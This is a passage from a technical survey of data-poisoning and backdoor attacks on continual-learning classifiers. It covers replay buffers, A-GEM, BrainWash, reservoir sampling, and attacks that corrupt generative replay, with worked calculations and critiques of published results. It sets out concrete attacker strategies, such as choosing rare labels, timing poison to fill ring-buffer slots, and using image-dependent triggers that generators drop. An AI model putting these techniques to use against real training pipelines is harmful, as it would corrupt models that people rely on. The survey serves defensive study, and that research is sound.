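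The protection also depends on the size of the replay gradient. When the model already classifies the stored examples correctly and confidently, their gradient is close to zero, so replay offers little resistance to a poisoned task until the loss on those examples has begun to rise. Suppose the stored and poisoned examples have equal shares of the loss, and the poisoned gradient points directly against the stored-example gradient and is three times as long. The loss on the stored examples then keeps rising until their gradient has tripled, at which point replay stops the increase.

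There may also be no single set of weights that suits both the old examples and the poisoned task. *Forgetting in Language Models* finds that forgetting also depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that even replaying all the old data doesn't always prevent forgetting, because task order and the correlation between tasks also matter.

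### How well a small buffer represents old data

Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, split the replay gradient for an old class $c$ into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{R}_c)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_c)+b_c(\theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the class's original training data, $\mathcal{R}_c$ is the part of it in the buffer, and $b_c$ is the error from using $\mathcal{R}_c$ in place of $D_c$. If the developer picks $n$ of the $N$ original examples at random, the expected squared length of this error before any replay is about $\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n}(1-\frac{n}{N})$, where $\sigma_c^2$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many stored examples. Repeated training on the same few examples can increase the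 error, because the model may memorise them while getting worse at classifying the rest of the class.

Replay protects old classes unevenly even without an attacker. Tamajo and colleagues gave every old class the same number of stored examples, and at every step some classes still lost much more accuracy than others. In 12% of the steps, the model largely forgot one class while classifying another slightly better than when it first learned that class. *Replay on Demand* (2026) finds a similar pattern in language models that continue their pretraining on new text. Replay at a fixed rate reduced forgetting overall, but the text sources that the model forgot most without replay were generally still the ones it forgot most with replay.

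Using gradients in the network's last layer, Tamajo and colleagues were able to predict which classes the model would forget most. The best single predictor was how strongly a class's error $b_c$ opposed its original gradient. This error tended to do more harm to classes that also suffered more interference from the new data, and controlled experiments were consistent with the new data causing the effect. These results come from clean tasks, and the predictions do not prove the mechanism. But if the mechanism also holds under attack, an attacker who controls the new data could both push the weights in a harmful direction and make the buffer a poorer guide to the old data.

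### A-GEM's projection and its limits

Some replay methods use the buffer to check each update instead of adding a replay term to the loss. GEM checks each update against every earlier task separately, which becomes slow as tasks accumulate. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced these checks with a single one and made training about 100 times faster.

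Let $g$ be the gradient on the new examples and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on a random batch from the whole buffer. If $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}\ge 0$, A-GEM uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise it uses

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

The subtraction removes the part of $g$ that points against $g_{\text{ref}}$. The resulting vector $\tilde g$ is orthogonal to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a small step along $-\tilde g$ leaves the average loss on the batch roughly unchanged. $\tilde g$ is the closest vector to $g$ that meets this condition.

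Take an invented network with two weights and two old tasks, whose stored examples give the gradients $g_1=(3,-1)$ and $g_2=(-1,3)$. Their average is $g_{\text{ref}}=(1,1)$. An attacker who wants to erase task 2 poisons the new data so that its gradient is $g=(1,-3)$, the exact reverse of $g_2$. Since $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}=-2$, A-GEM steps in. With $g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}=2$, the projected gradient is

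$$\tilde g=(1,-3)-\frac{-2}{2}(1,1)=(2,-2)$$

The table gives the approximate change in each loss after one step of size 0.01. Positive numbers mean damage.

| Method | Gradient used | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average of old tasks | Poisoned task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (1, −3) | −0.06 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| A-GEM | (2, −2) | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| GEM | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

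A-GEM holds the average steady, as designed, but four fifths of the damage to task 2 gets through because an improvement on task 1 offsets it in the average. GEM blocks the damage completely but learns nothing from the batch. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) also notes that A-GEM's averaged check can allow forgetting on an individual task. When Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two methods on clean data, GEM had less forgetting on its worst-affected task and A-GEM had better average accuracy. The difference was clearest on the stored examples.

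Both methods also check only the examples in the buffer. If the stored examples of task 2 don't include some kinds of image, an update can harm the model's accuracy on those images without failing either check. A-GEM has a further source of error because each check uses only a sample of the buffer. In Chaudhry and colleagues' test on scrambled digits, the sample was 256 examples from a buffer that grew to about 4,000.

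The checks are also accurate only for very small steps. Suppose the average loss on the old tasks has a curvature of 10 in every direction. A step of size 0.01 along $-\tilde g$ then raises that loss by $\frac{1}{2}\times 10\times 0.01^2\times 8=0.004$, where 8 is the squared length of $\tilde g$. After 250 steps of the same length, each at right angles to the current $g_{\text{ref}}$, the loss has risen by 1. Ordinary replay would push the loss back down, but A-GEM only removes the part of each new update that conflicts with the buffer, so it has no term to reverse the rise.

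### BrainWash against replay

Abbasi and colleagues tested BrainWash on two methods that add replayed examples to the loss: basic experience replay (ER) and ER-ACE. ER-ACE calculates the loss for new images over only the current task's classes, so that learning them disrupts less of what the network has learned about old classes. The victim models learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, with one shared head and no task labels at test time. Each model stored 1,000 examples. Divided evenly, that is about 11 of the 500 original training images for each of the 90 old classes.

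The attacker poisoned the last task with noise bounded at 0.3 and did not try to preserve accuracy on that task. One version of the attack used reconstructed old data, as in the tests on EWC. In the other, the attacker could read the buffer but not change it.

| Method | Last task's data | BWT (points) | Forgetting added (points) | Last-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Clean | −18.9 | – | 71.2% |
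| ER | Poisoned, buffer hidden | −23.1 | 4.2 | 53.8% |
| ER | Poisoned, buffer readable | −27.7 | 8.8 | 49.5% |
| ER-ACE | Clean | −9.8 | – | 80.1% |
| ER-ACE | Poisoned, buffer hidden | −16.6 | 6.8 | 55.1% |
| ER-ACE | Poisoned, buffer readable | −17.0 | 7.2 | 55.9% |

Clean stored examples therefore did not prevent extra forgetting. The attack was also easy to notice because accuracy on the last task fell by 17 to 25 points.

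Letting the attacker read the buffer doubled the added forgetting for ER but made almost no difference for ER-ACE. The gap for ER is somewhat surprising, because reconstructed images had worked about as well as real ones for EWC. The reconstructions may have been worse in this setting, but these are single figures without error bars. The attack also raises the loss on the stored examples, which replay protects most directly. An attacker who can read the buffer might do better by targeting old images unlike any in it.

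These results can't be compared directly with EWC's. The same kind of attack at the same noise bound added three to six times as much forgetting to EWC (23.9 points), but the models were tested differently. The EWC model was given the task each test image came from and had a separate head for each task, while the replay models had to choose among all 100 classes. With a shared head, forgetting includes errors in which the model assigns old images to new classes. Poison that prevents the model from learning the new classes properly could reduce these errors and so hide some of the damage. The replay models had also forgotten more before any attack, so they had less accuracy left to lose.

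The replay results also lack a uniform-noise control. For EWC, uniform noise of the same strength added 7.0 points of forgetting, about as much as the full attack added for ER-ACE and more than it added for ER when the buffer was hidden. The replay results therefore don't clearly meet even the weakest standard for a shared weakness, which is that the attack causes more harm than random noise. The best evidence that BrainWash does more than add noise comes from the two attacks on ER, which had the same noise bound but differed by 4.6 points. This suggests that the design of the noise mattered, though for ER-ACE the difference was only 0.4 points.

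A third problem is that the attacker chose the noise by predicting how plain fine-tuning on the new task, without replayed examples, would change the weights. An attack built for replay might do considerably more damage, so replay could look safer than it is.

### Later tests and attacks adapted to replay

Adding replay to the attacker's prediction is not enough to adapt BrainWash to a learner that replays stored examples. BrainWash simulates one training step ahead, and the replay gradient at that step depends only on the current weights and the buffer, not on the attacker's noise. Including that gradient therefore leaves the best noise unchanged to first order. Replay has its main effect later, when the loss on old examples has risen and their gradient has grown. To account for that effect, the attacker would have to simulate several steps, which takes more computation.

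The attacks by Kluss and Bunzel come closer to this, because the attacker knows the victim's learning method and trains a copy of the model. Their Attraction-Coincident attack moves the incoming task's images towards the previous class, and forgetting in ER-ACE and iCaRL increased in over 60% of cases. This is weak evidence, because forgetting would increase by chance in about half the cases if the attack had no effect. Their Repulsion-Coincident attack moves the images away from the previous class, and it lowered accuracy on that class's clean data in most cases for both methods. Kluss and Bunzel did not compare either attack with random noise of the same size.

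In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) also report a result for BrainWash against ER, this time on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was much lower and forgetting greater than in their clean run, but they do not explain how they carried out the attack. Their own attack leaves the new task and the buffer clean and changes only which stored examples the model replays. It still caused severe forgetting, which suggests that clean examples protect old tasks only if the model replays a suitable mix of them.

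Abbasi and colleagues used a single buffer size and note that a different one could change their results significantly. A larger random sample should represent the old data better and so make poison in a new task less harmful. Sharshar and colleagues found that larger buffers made their own attack on ER-ACE stronger, because the attacker had more examples to choose from, but this result does not apply to an attacker who can alter only the new task. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) also varies the buffer size, from 1% to 10% of each class's data, but its attacker can change the stored labels.

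## Poisoned examples inside the memory buffer

A replay buffer gives old tasks some protection when it holds only clean examples, but it can prolong the effect of a poisoned one. A method that stores no data trains on a poisoned example only during the task that contains it, and later training can reduce its effect on the weights. A replay method may copy the example into its buffer and train on it again during every later task, even if the attacker can no longer submit anything.

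### How poison enters, stays and leaves

Many replay methods fill the buffer by reservoir sampling, which works without knowing how long the data stream will be. With $m$ slots, the program stores the first $m$ examples. When the $n$th example arrives after that, the program stores it with probability $m/n$, and if it does, it overwrites a slot picked at random. The new arrival therefore replaces any particular stored example with probability $\frac{m}{n}\times\frac{1}{m}=\frac{1}{n}$. If every earlier example had a chance of $m/(n-1)$ of being in the buffer, its chance is now

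$$\frac{m}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{m}{n}$$

which is also the new arrival's chance. Every example seen so far is thus equally likely to be in the buffer. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) points out that the rule cannot tell informative examples from redundant ones. It cannot tell true labels from false ones either, so poison enters at the same rate as everything else.

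Suppose a model learns five tasks of 10,000 examples each, with 500 buffer slots, and an attacker poisons 500 examples in the first task. After that task, each example has a 5% chance of being in the buffer, so the expected number of poisoned examples there is 25. This number falls to 12.5 after the second task and 5 after the fifth, but only because later tasks take over the slots. Poison makes up about 5% of the stored examples from the first task throughout. The actual count varies by about 5 either way after the first task and about 2 after the fifth, and the chance that no poisoned examples remain at the end is below 1%.

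How often the model trains on these examples depends on the batch size. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, went through each task's data once, in batches of 10 new and 10 replayed examples. With those settings, a task of 10,000 examples involves 10,000 replays, so an example that stays in the buffer for the whole task comes up about 20 times. After $n$ examples, the expected poisoned share of the buffer is $500/n$. The expected number of poisoned replays between example $a$ and example $b$ is therefore about

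$$\int_a^b \frac{500}{n}\,dn = 500\,\ln\frac{b}{a}$$

for the tasks after the first. During the first task, the share stays at about 5%.

| Task | Poisoned examples in the buffer at the end | Share of the buffer | Poisoned replays during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5% | 500 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 2.5% | 347 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 1.7% | 203 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 1.3% | 144 |
| 5 | 5 | 1% | 112 |

Training on the four clean tasks thus adds about 800 poisoned replays, more than the 500 poisoned examples the attacker supplied. These replays make up 1% of the training examples in those tasks. A model that makes many passes over each task's data would see several times as many poisoned replays.

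The expected number of poisoned replays doesn't depend on the buffer size, because the poisoned share is the same on average in large and small buffers. But the actual number varies more with a small buffer. A 50-slot buffer would hold no poisoned examples after the fifth task about 60% of the time. Any poisoned example it did hold would be replayed about 200 times per task.

It is unclear how much harm so few examples can do. On clean data, Chaudhry and colleagues found that storing just one example per class improved accuracy by 7% to 17%, which suggests that repeating a handful of poisoned images could also have a broad effect. But *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues, 2022) reports that the region a model classifies correctly shrinks around the stored examples as training goes on. A model might therefore memorise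 a few poisoned images without learning to respond to the trigger in new ones.

### How the selection rule changes the odds

Other buffers reserve equal room for each class, so the poisoned share depends on how common the false label is. If each of the five tasks has two classes of equal size, each class gets 50 of the 500 slots. If all 500 poisoned examples also carry the same label, they make up 10% of the 5,000 examples with that label. The table shows how many poisoned examples the buffer would hold after the fifth task.

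| Selection rule | Expected poisoned examples | What would change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 5 | A longer stream lowers it |
| Equal slots, random choice within each class | 5 | 25 if only 1,000 examples carry the label, about 3 if 9,000 do |
| Equal slots, most recent examples of each class | 5 | 50 if the poisoned examples arrive last |
| Equal slots, examples closest to the class mean | 0 to 50 | Where the poisoned examples lie relative to the mean |

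An attacker can exploit a balanced buffer by choosing a rare label. With a ring buffer, which keeps the most recent examples of each class, the attacker can also benefit from timing. Once a class stops appearing in the stream, its slots don't change, so any poison in them stays until the end of training.

Selection by closeness to the mean is the hardest case to predict. The program averages the network's internal features over a class and stores the examples nearest to that average. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that backdoored images often form a cluster well apart from clean images. The program would then rarely select them, as long as they were a minority of the class. However, some attacks avoid this separation, and an attacker who could place poisoned images near the mean might fill every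 slot. A related rule stores examples near several cluster centres, and one of those centres could fall inside the poisoned cluster.

iCaRL, which also picks stored examples to represent the class mean, has a further weakness. It classifies a test input by finding the class whose stored examples have the nearest average, so a poisoned example in the buffer can change its answers without any further training.

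These are predictions from the rules, since Chaudhry and colleagues compared the rules only on clean data. Reservoir sampling worked best in their tests, except when the buffer held fewer than about three examples per class. Buffers that small often lost every example of some earlier classes. Chance alone would explain this, because with an average of one slot per class, about 37% of equally common classes have no stored example. Poisoned examples can disappear from a very small buffer in the same way.

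### Poison that arrives as ordinary data

An attacker who can submit training data does not need access to the buffer, because the replay method stores some of the poisoned examples there. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack on 11 incremental learning methods, including the replay methods ER, A-GEM and iCaRL. The attacker knew nothing about the model and saw only the current task's data. As in BadNets, the attacker put a small checkerboard trigger in the corner of each poisoned image and gave all of these images the same label.

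On ten tasks of scrambled digits, poisoning a single task lowered accuracy on triggered images from other tasks too. The drop was still obvious when only 0.1% of one task's data, or about 60 images, was poisoned. The effect was weaker on CIFAR photographs. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models, which forgot much of what they had learned on these harder images, forgot the backdoor as well.

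They also point out that a sequence of tasks gives an attacker many opportunities. If an attacker has a 30% chance of poisoning each of ten tasks, and the attempts are independent, the chance of poisoning at least one is 97%. A replay method can collect poisoned examples from several of these attempts in the same buffer.

An attacker may be able to find out which examples the model has stored. Bonicelli and colleagues tried to pick out the stored examples from a task's full training set by checking how confidently the model classified slightly altered copies of each one. The method did better than chance and worked best when the buffer was small. An attacker who could query the model this way might discover that none of the poison had been stored and submit more, though Bonicelli and colleagues did not test such an attack.

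### Direct access to stored examples

Write access to the buffer makes an attacker much more powerful, because they no longer depend on the selection rule and can corrupt examples that were clean when stored. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, from August 2026, tests an extreme version of this attack. Its model learned to classify eight classes of network traffic, one normal and seven attacks, with two new classes in each of four rounds. After each round, the program rebuilt the buffer and the attacker changed the label of every stored example to a different class at random. The attacker had no access to the model's weights.

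The buffer held 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training data, and the attacker flipped all the labels in every case. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average, over the eight classes, of a score that combines missed detections and false alarms.

| Buffer | Final accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.52% | 0.001 |
| Clean labels | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| 1% of each class, all labels flipped | 0.53% | 0.207 |
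| 5% of each class, all labels flipped | 0.52% | 0.224 |
| 10% of each class, all labels flipped | 0.52% | 0.208 |

The attack removed all the protection that replay had provided. The last round's two classes account for 1,181 of the 227,723 test examples, so a model that got only those right would have an accuracy of 0.52%. The poisoned model's macro-F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.22 are what one would expect if it recognised these two classes well and misclassified nearly all the older traffic, because the flipped labels never included the right answer. The researchers suggest instead that it put almost everything into a single class, but a model that did so with this accuracy would have had a macro-F1 close to zero, as the model without replay did.

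The attack therefore reduced accuracy no more than deleting the buffer would have. The experiment shows that replay depends on correct labels, but not how many wrong ones it can tolerate. It also used one dataset and one random seed, tested no defences, and showed the model normal traffic only in the first round. In a second set of clean tests, where normal traffic appeared in every round, a model without replay still ended with 77% accuracy. The attack was not run in that more realistic setting.

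Partial corruption does less damage. Bonicelli and colleagues imitated labelling mistakes by giving some examples a random wrong label as they entered the buffer of DER++, a replay method that stores the model's earlier outputs along with each example and its label. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 37.1% with a clean buffer to 36.1%, 31.4% and 28.7% as the mislabelling rate rose. The paper prints the rates as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.25%, but they are probably 1%, 10% and 25%, because 0.25% of what appears to be a 500-slot buffer would be only about one example.

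Bonicelli and colleagues also tested LiDER, a training penalty that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in stored images. LiDER raised accuracy at every error rate, but it did not reduce the drop in accuracy at the highest rate, which was 8.5 points from the clean value with LiDER and 8.4 without it.

The attacker in the intrusion-detection study also used write access to plant a backdoor. The attacker changed the recorded packet timing in some stored examples and labelled them as normal traffic, so that real attacks with the same timing would pass as harmless. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. Macro-F1 fell further, to between 0.89 and 0.97.

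The reported attack success rate was at least 95% in all nine measurements, but three exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a true share of test inputs. The researchers calculated the rate by dividing the extra misclassifications by the number of newly triggered examples, so ordinary differences between training runs and triggers left over from earlier rounds could inflate it. The other six measurements, which ranged from 95.1% to 100%, indicate that the backdoor worked, but this method makes the exact rates uncertain.

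An attacker can also increase forgetting by biasing which stored examples the model replays, as Sharshar and colleagues showed.

### Does replay amplify a backdoor?

Two 2026 papers on Internet-of-Things systems, such as networks of industrial sensors, claim that replaying poisoned examples strengthens a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, Tim and Kuniyilh (2026) argue that each replay strengthens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. They expect a stronger effect in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar inputs similar internal features, because replay would keep pulling triggered inputs towards the target class. In a comparison table, they rate "replay amplification" as absent in ordinary training, present in continual learning and strong in contrastive continual learning. They report no experiments to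 support these ratings.

Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, make a similar argument and do report an experiment, but it doesn't test replay. Their model used SI, a regularisation method related to EWC, and they describe no memory buffer. When 20% of the normal-traffic training examples carried the trigger, the model's F1 score was 0.93 on clean data, compared with 0.94 for a clean model. On triggered data it was about 0.7, which they count as a successful attack.

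Replay amplifies poisoning in the sense that the model trains on poisoned examples more often. In the worked example, it adds about 800 exposures during four clean tasks. These extra exposures don't necessarily strengthen the backdoor. Replaying a poisoned example, like replaying a clean one, has little effect while the model confidently predicts the stored label. It pushes the weights back only if later training weakens the association between the trigger and that label. This suggests that replay would mainly maintain a backdoor, though it could strengthen one that the model had only partly learned.

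The rest of the buffer may do little to weaken a backdoor. Correctly labelled cat images can counteract a similar image that is mislabelled, but ordinary stored images contain no trigger, so they provide little information about how the model should classify images that do. A-GEM gives poisoned examples less influence than ordinary replay does, because it uses the buffer only to check updates. If 2% of the buffer is poisoned and all the gradients are equally large, the poisoned examples contribute about 2% of the average gradient. Their influence could still grow if the model classified the clean examples well and began to forget the backdoor.

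Existing results do not separate these effects of the buffer from the effects of poisoning that remain in the weights. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first of ten tasks, EWC's average accuracy on triggered images fell to 14.5%, about 80 points below its normal level. EWC has no buffer, so a backdoor can spread or last without replay. At that poisoning rate, a 500-slot reservoir would hold no poisoned images about 60% of the time, even at the end of the first task. Measuring the buffer's contribution would require removing the poisoned items from it and leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

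### What cleaning can and cannot remove

A buffer is small enough to inspect. A person could look through 500 images and remove a cat labelled "dog", or an image with an odd patch in the corner. Cleaning helps most when done early. In the worked example, removing all the poison after the first task prevents about 800 later replays, compared with about 460 if it is removed after the second. Inspection is much less reliable for clean-label poison, whose changes may be too small to see.

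Automatic checks usually need more data than a buffer contains. Zhong and colleagues tested activation clustering, which looks for differences in how the network processes clean and poisoned images. They grouped a task's training images by predicted class, reduced each image's internal activations to two numbers and split each group into two clusters. They considered a cluster suspicious if it was clearly separate and about as large as the expected amount of poisoned data.

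When 3,000 of a task's 60,000 training images carried the trigger, the suspicious cluster contained 3,021 images, of which 2,896 were poisoned. The check found 96.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 125 clean ones. At the same detection rate, it would leave about one poisoned image in the worked example's buffer after the first task, instead of 25. But the test searched the full training data of a model that uses generative replay, and the expected cluster size was based on a poisoning rate that a real defender wouldn't know. Tim and Kuniyilh expect clustering to work less well on small buffers. In the worked example, a check after the fifth task would have to find about five poisoned images, so checking new data before storing it looks more promising.

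Even perfect cleaning doesn't undo what the model has already learned. By the end of the first task, the model in the worked example has trained on 500 poisoned examples and replayed poisoned examples about 500 more times. Deleting the stored copies prevents further replay but doesn't change the weights. Correcting their labels could do more, because the model would then learn to give the right answer when the trigger is present. Zhong and colleagues propose fine-tuning on corrected examples but don't report how well the trigger works afterwards. With DER++, the developer would also need to replace the stored outputs, which may still favour the attacker's label after the stored label is corrected.

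Zhu and colleagues found that a backdoor can return after a defence appears to have removed it. They studied ordinary networks after three existing defences had reduced the attack success rate to a low level. A few rounds of fine-tuning on data with a small number of poisoned samples raised the rate back above 80% in most cases. Clean models given the same fine-tuning largely resisted the attack, which suggests that the repaired models had kept traces of the backdoor. Replay could accidentally have the same effect if cleaning missed a few poisoned examples in the buffer, although Zhu and colleagues did not test continual learners.

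One proposed defense treats backdoor removal as deliberate forgetting. The defender trains the model on altered images designed to closely resemble the backdoor's effect while disturbing the original task as little as possible. In the reported tests, the attack success rate stayed low even after attempts to reactivate the backdoor. The method needs a small set of clean data, which a carefully checked buffer might provide. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) warns that more aggressive updates meant to remove a backdoor can also damage legitimate knowledge.

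Some backdoors don't depend on the buffer, so a developer could inspect every stored example and find nothing wrong. The Latent Task Backdoor of Guo and colleagues directly alters weights while the model trains on one task. It targets the weights that matter most to that task because later training tends to change them little.

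## Poisoning methods that generate their replay data

Generative replay discards each task's data and keeps only a generator that imitates it, so developers have no stored examples to inspect. Poison can persist in the weights of the generator, the classifier or both, and the two networks supply training material for later tasks.

### The replay loop

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, introduced the design that most attack studies use, known as deep generative replay (DGR). When a new task arrives, the program:

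1. draws imitations of old inputs from the saved generator;
2. labels them with the saved classifier;
3. trains the classifier on the new task's data and the labelled imitations;
4. trains the generator on the new inputs and the imitations, so that it can imitate both;
5. saves the two networks for the next round.

For task $i$, the classifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)=r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta_i),y)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[\ell(f(x';\theta_i),f(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

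where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $r$ is the weight on the new task's data $D_i$, and $G_{i-1}$ is the saved generator. The second term contains nothing real. Its images come from the generator, and its "correct" answers come from the old classifier. If either network makes a mistake, the mistake becomes a training target, and the new classifier lowers its loss by repeating it. Mistakes in a classifier's weights can't alter the images and labels in a stored buffer.

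On simple clean data, such mistakes build up slowly. Shin and colleagues trained a classifier on real digits and then four more in a chain, each only on data generated by the previous pair of networks. Accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56%. They saw some loss on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and they call the method's dependence on the generator's quality a defect.

How much poison remains in the replay data depends on how well the generator copies it. Suppose poisoned images make up 4% of what the generator learns for one task, and each retraining multiplies that share by $q$. After four retrainings the share is $4\%\times q^4$, which is 0.25% if $q=0.5$, 4% if $q=1$, and 9.8% if $q=1.25$.

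### An attack that takes effect after the task is over

*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) presents an attack on generative replay. The attacker wants the classifier to forget the poisoned task soon (effectiveness), accuracy on the task to stay high while the developer is still training on it (stealth), and the attack to withstand defences that screen the data or repair the model (robustness). The attack needs no trigger at test time, because the goal is to make the model fail on ordinary images.

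The attacker can alter only the current task's training data, and never sees the victim's weights or replayed images. The attack must therefore happen before the next task begins, because after that the old data is gone and its generator is finished. But the attacker doesn't yet know what the next task will be, and so can't calculate which changes would cause the most forgetting. Simply mislabelling images is not stealthy enough. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards.

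Their solution uses a backdoor with a different trigger for every image, which Nguyen and Tran had developed in 2020. A small network $B_{y'}$ produces the trigger for image $x$ and false label $y'$. The attacker prepares three kinds of training example:

| Share of the data | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $x$ with its own trigger, $B_{y'}(x)$ | False label $y'$ |
| 15% | $x$ with a trigger made for another image, $B_{y'}(\hat x)$ | True label |
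| 60% | $x$ unchanged | True label |

The second kind teaches the classifier that a trigger works only on the image it was made for. The attacker trains the trigger networks together with a substitute classifier and adds the penalty $\|x-\hat x\|/\|B_{y'}(x)-B_{y'}(\hat x)\|$, which is large when two different images get similar triggers.

During the poisoned task, the victim's classifier learns to give the false label only when an image contains a trigger, so it still classifies clean test images correctly. The generator learns from the same data but compresses it, and tends to lose triggers that vary with the image. It may then produce a 0 with no trigger but the label "1". Training on such pairs during the next task teaches the classifier to mislabel clean images. If the generator copied the triggers perfectly, the classifier would keep its backdoor and still classify clean images correctly,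 so the attack would fail.

The table gives accuracy on clean test images from earlier tasks. The generator was a conditional GAN, which produces an image for a requested label. The attacker poisoned every task. Some results appear only as curves.

| Data | No replay | Clean replay | Poisoned replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five pairs of digits | 0% | High | About 25% |
| CIFAR-10, five pairs of classes | 0% | Partly recovered | 0% |
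| Clothing images, then digits | 14% | 66% | 17% |
| MNIST with scrambled pixels | 20% | Improved | Most of the gain lost |

Accuracy on the current digits stayed near 100%. The attack also increased forgetting over ten tasks of handwritten letters and digits. When the generator was a variational autoencoder instead, the attack cut accuracy on the clothing images from 91% to 27%.

These are large amounts of poison. With 15% triggered images and 10% of the second kind, accuracy on earlier digits was still only about 30%, but with 5% of each it stayed above 70%. In another test at 5%, the attacker's substitute classifier had a different design from the victim's, and accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. Oddly, the attacker who knew less did more damage, which suggests that results with small amounts of poison vary considerably between set-ups.

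Kang and colleagues tested one defence, an outlier detector that discards a chosen fraction of the generated images. Discarding 15%, 25% or 35% improved accuracy on earlier digits a little, but it stayed below 50%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near zero. The detector had easily caught clean images with flipped labels, so the generator's distortions seem to have made the bad examples harder to spot. Kang and colleagues did not test neural cleansing, a defence that searches for one pattern that makes the model assign every image to the same class, relying instead on earlier evidence that it misses triggers that vary between images.

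### How well the evidence supports the mechanism

Two experiments support the idea that the generator drops the triggers. In the first, Kang and colleagues trained generators on data with different shares of triggered images and counted the triggers in the output with a 97% accurate detector. A fixed white square appeared about as often in the output as in the training data, but when 90% of the training images carried image-dependent triggers, only 40% of the generated images did. Variety in the triggers was not enough to cause this drop, because a generator easily reproduced shapes in random colours and positions.

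The second experiment trained a new classifier only on generated images. The ASR was 100% with the white square and zero with image-dependent triggers. Kang and colleagues calculate ASR here as the share of triggered images that the classifier gets wrong, so the classifier with an ASR of zero must have learned the correct labels, even though a quarter of the generator's training images had false labels. This result is consistent with the loss of the triggers, but it's hard to reconcile with the claim that the remaining false labels cause severe forgetting.

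Their count of bad labels raises a similar doubt. After five digit tasks, an independent classifier disagreed with 24% of the generated labels. Confusions between the two digits of the same task accounted for only about 5 of those 24 percentage points. For the rest, the classifier predicted a digit from another task. Either the attack used false labels from outside the task, or many of the images were too garbled to recognise. If they were garbled, the attack may work partly by ruining the generator, a different mechanism from separating triggers from labels.

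How the replayed images are labelled also matters. Kang and colleagues used a separate generator for each task, which produced both the images and their labels. In the original replay loop, the old classifier labels the generated images, and the attack leaves that classifier accurate on images with no trigger. It should therefore label a clean-looking 0 correctly, whatever label the poisoned original had. Kang and colleagues argue that a single generator would be easier to attack because the attacker could poison it repeatedly, but they didn't test a design in which the old classifier labels the images.

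### Mislabelled and disguised images

Liu and Ditzler tested PACOL on DGR with much less poison. They placed it in the last two of five tasks and measured accuracy on the first. As in their tests on EWC, the poison was either mislabelled images from the first task or correctly labelled but disguised images from the new tasks. The table gives first-task accuracy with 3% poison, averaged over ten runs.

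| Method and data | Clean | Disguised, weights known | Disguised, model design unknown | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2% | 58.2% | 61.8% | 41.1% |
| SI, rotated digits | 54.5% | 49.3% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| DGR, rotated digits | 93.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 22.4% |
| DGR, pairs of digits | 87.1% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 8.9% |
| DGR, pairs of house numbers | 71.0% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 20.1% |
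| DGR, CIFAR-10 pairs | 78.3% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 71.9% |

Liu and Ditzler conclude that DGR is more vulnerable than the regularisation methods. The gap is large for mislabelled images. With 1% poison on rotated digits, DGR's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 49.6%, while EWC's fell from 63.2% to 60.8%. But the EWC model was a simpler network that reached only 66% on the newest task even without poison, compared with 95% for DGR, and a model that learns little from a task also learns little from any poison in it. Disguised images hurt DGR and SI by similar amounts on rotated digits.

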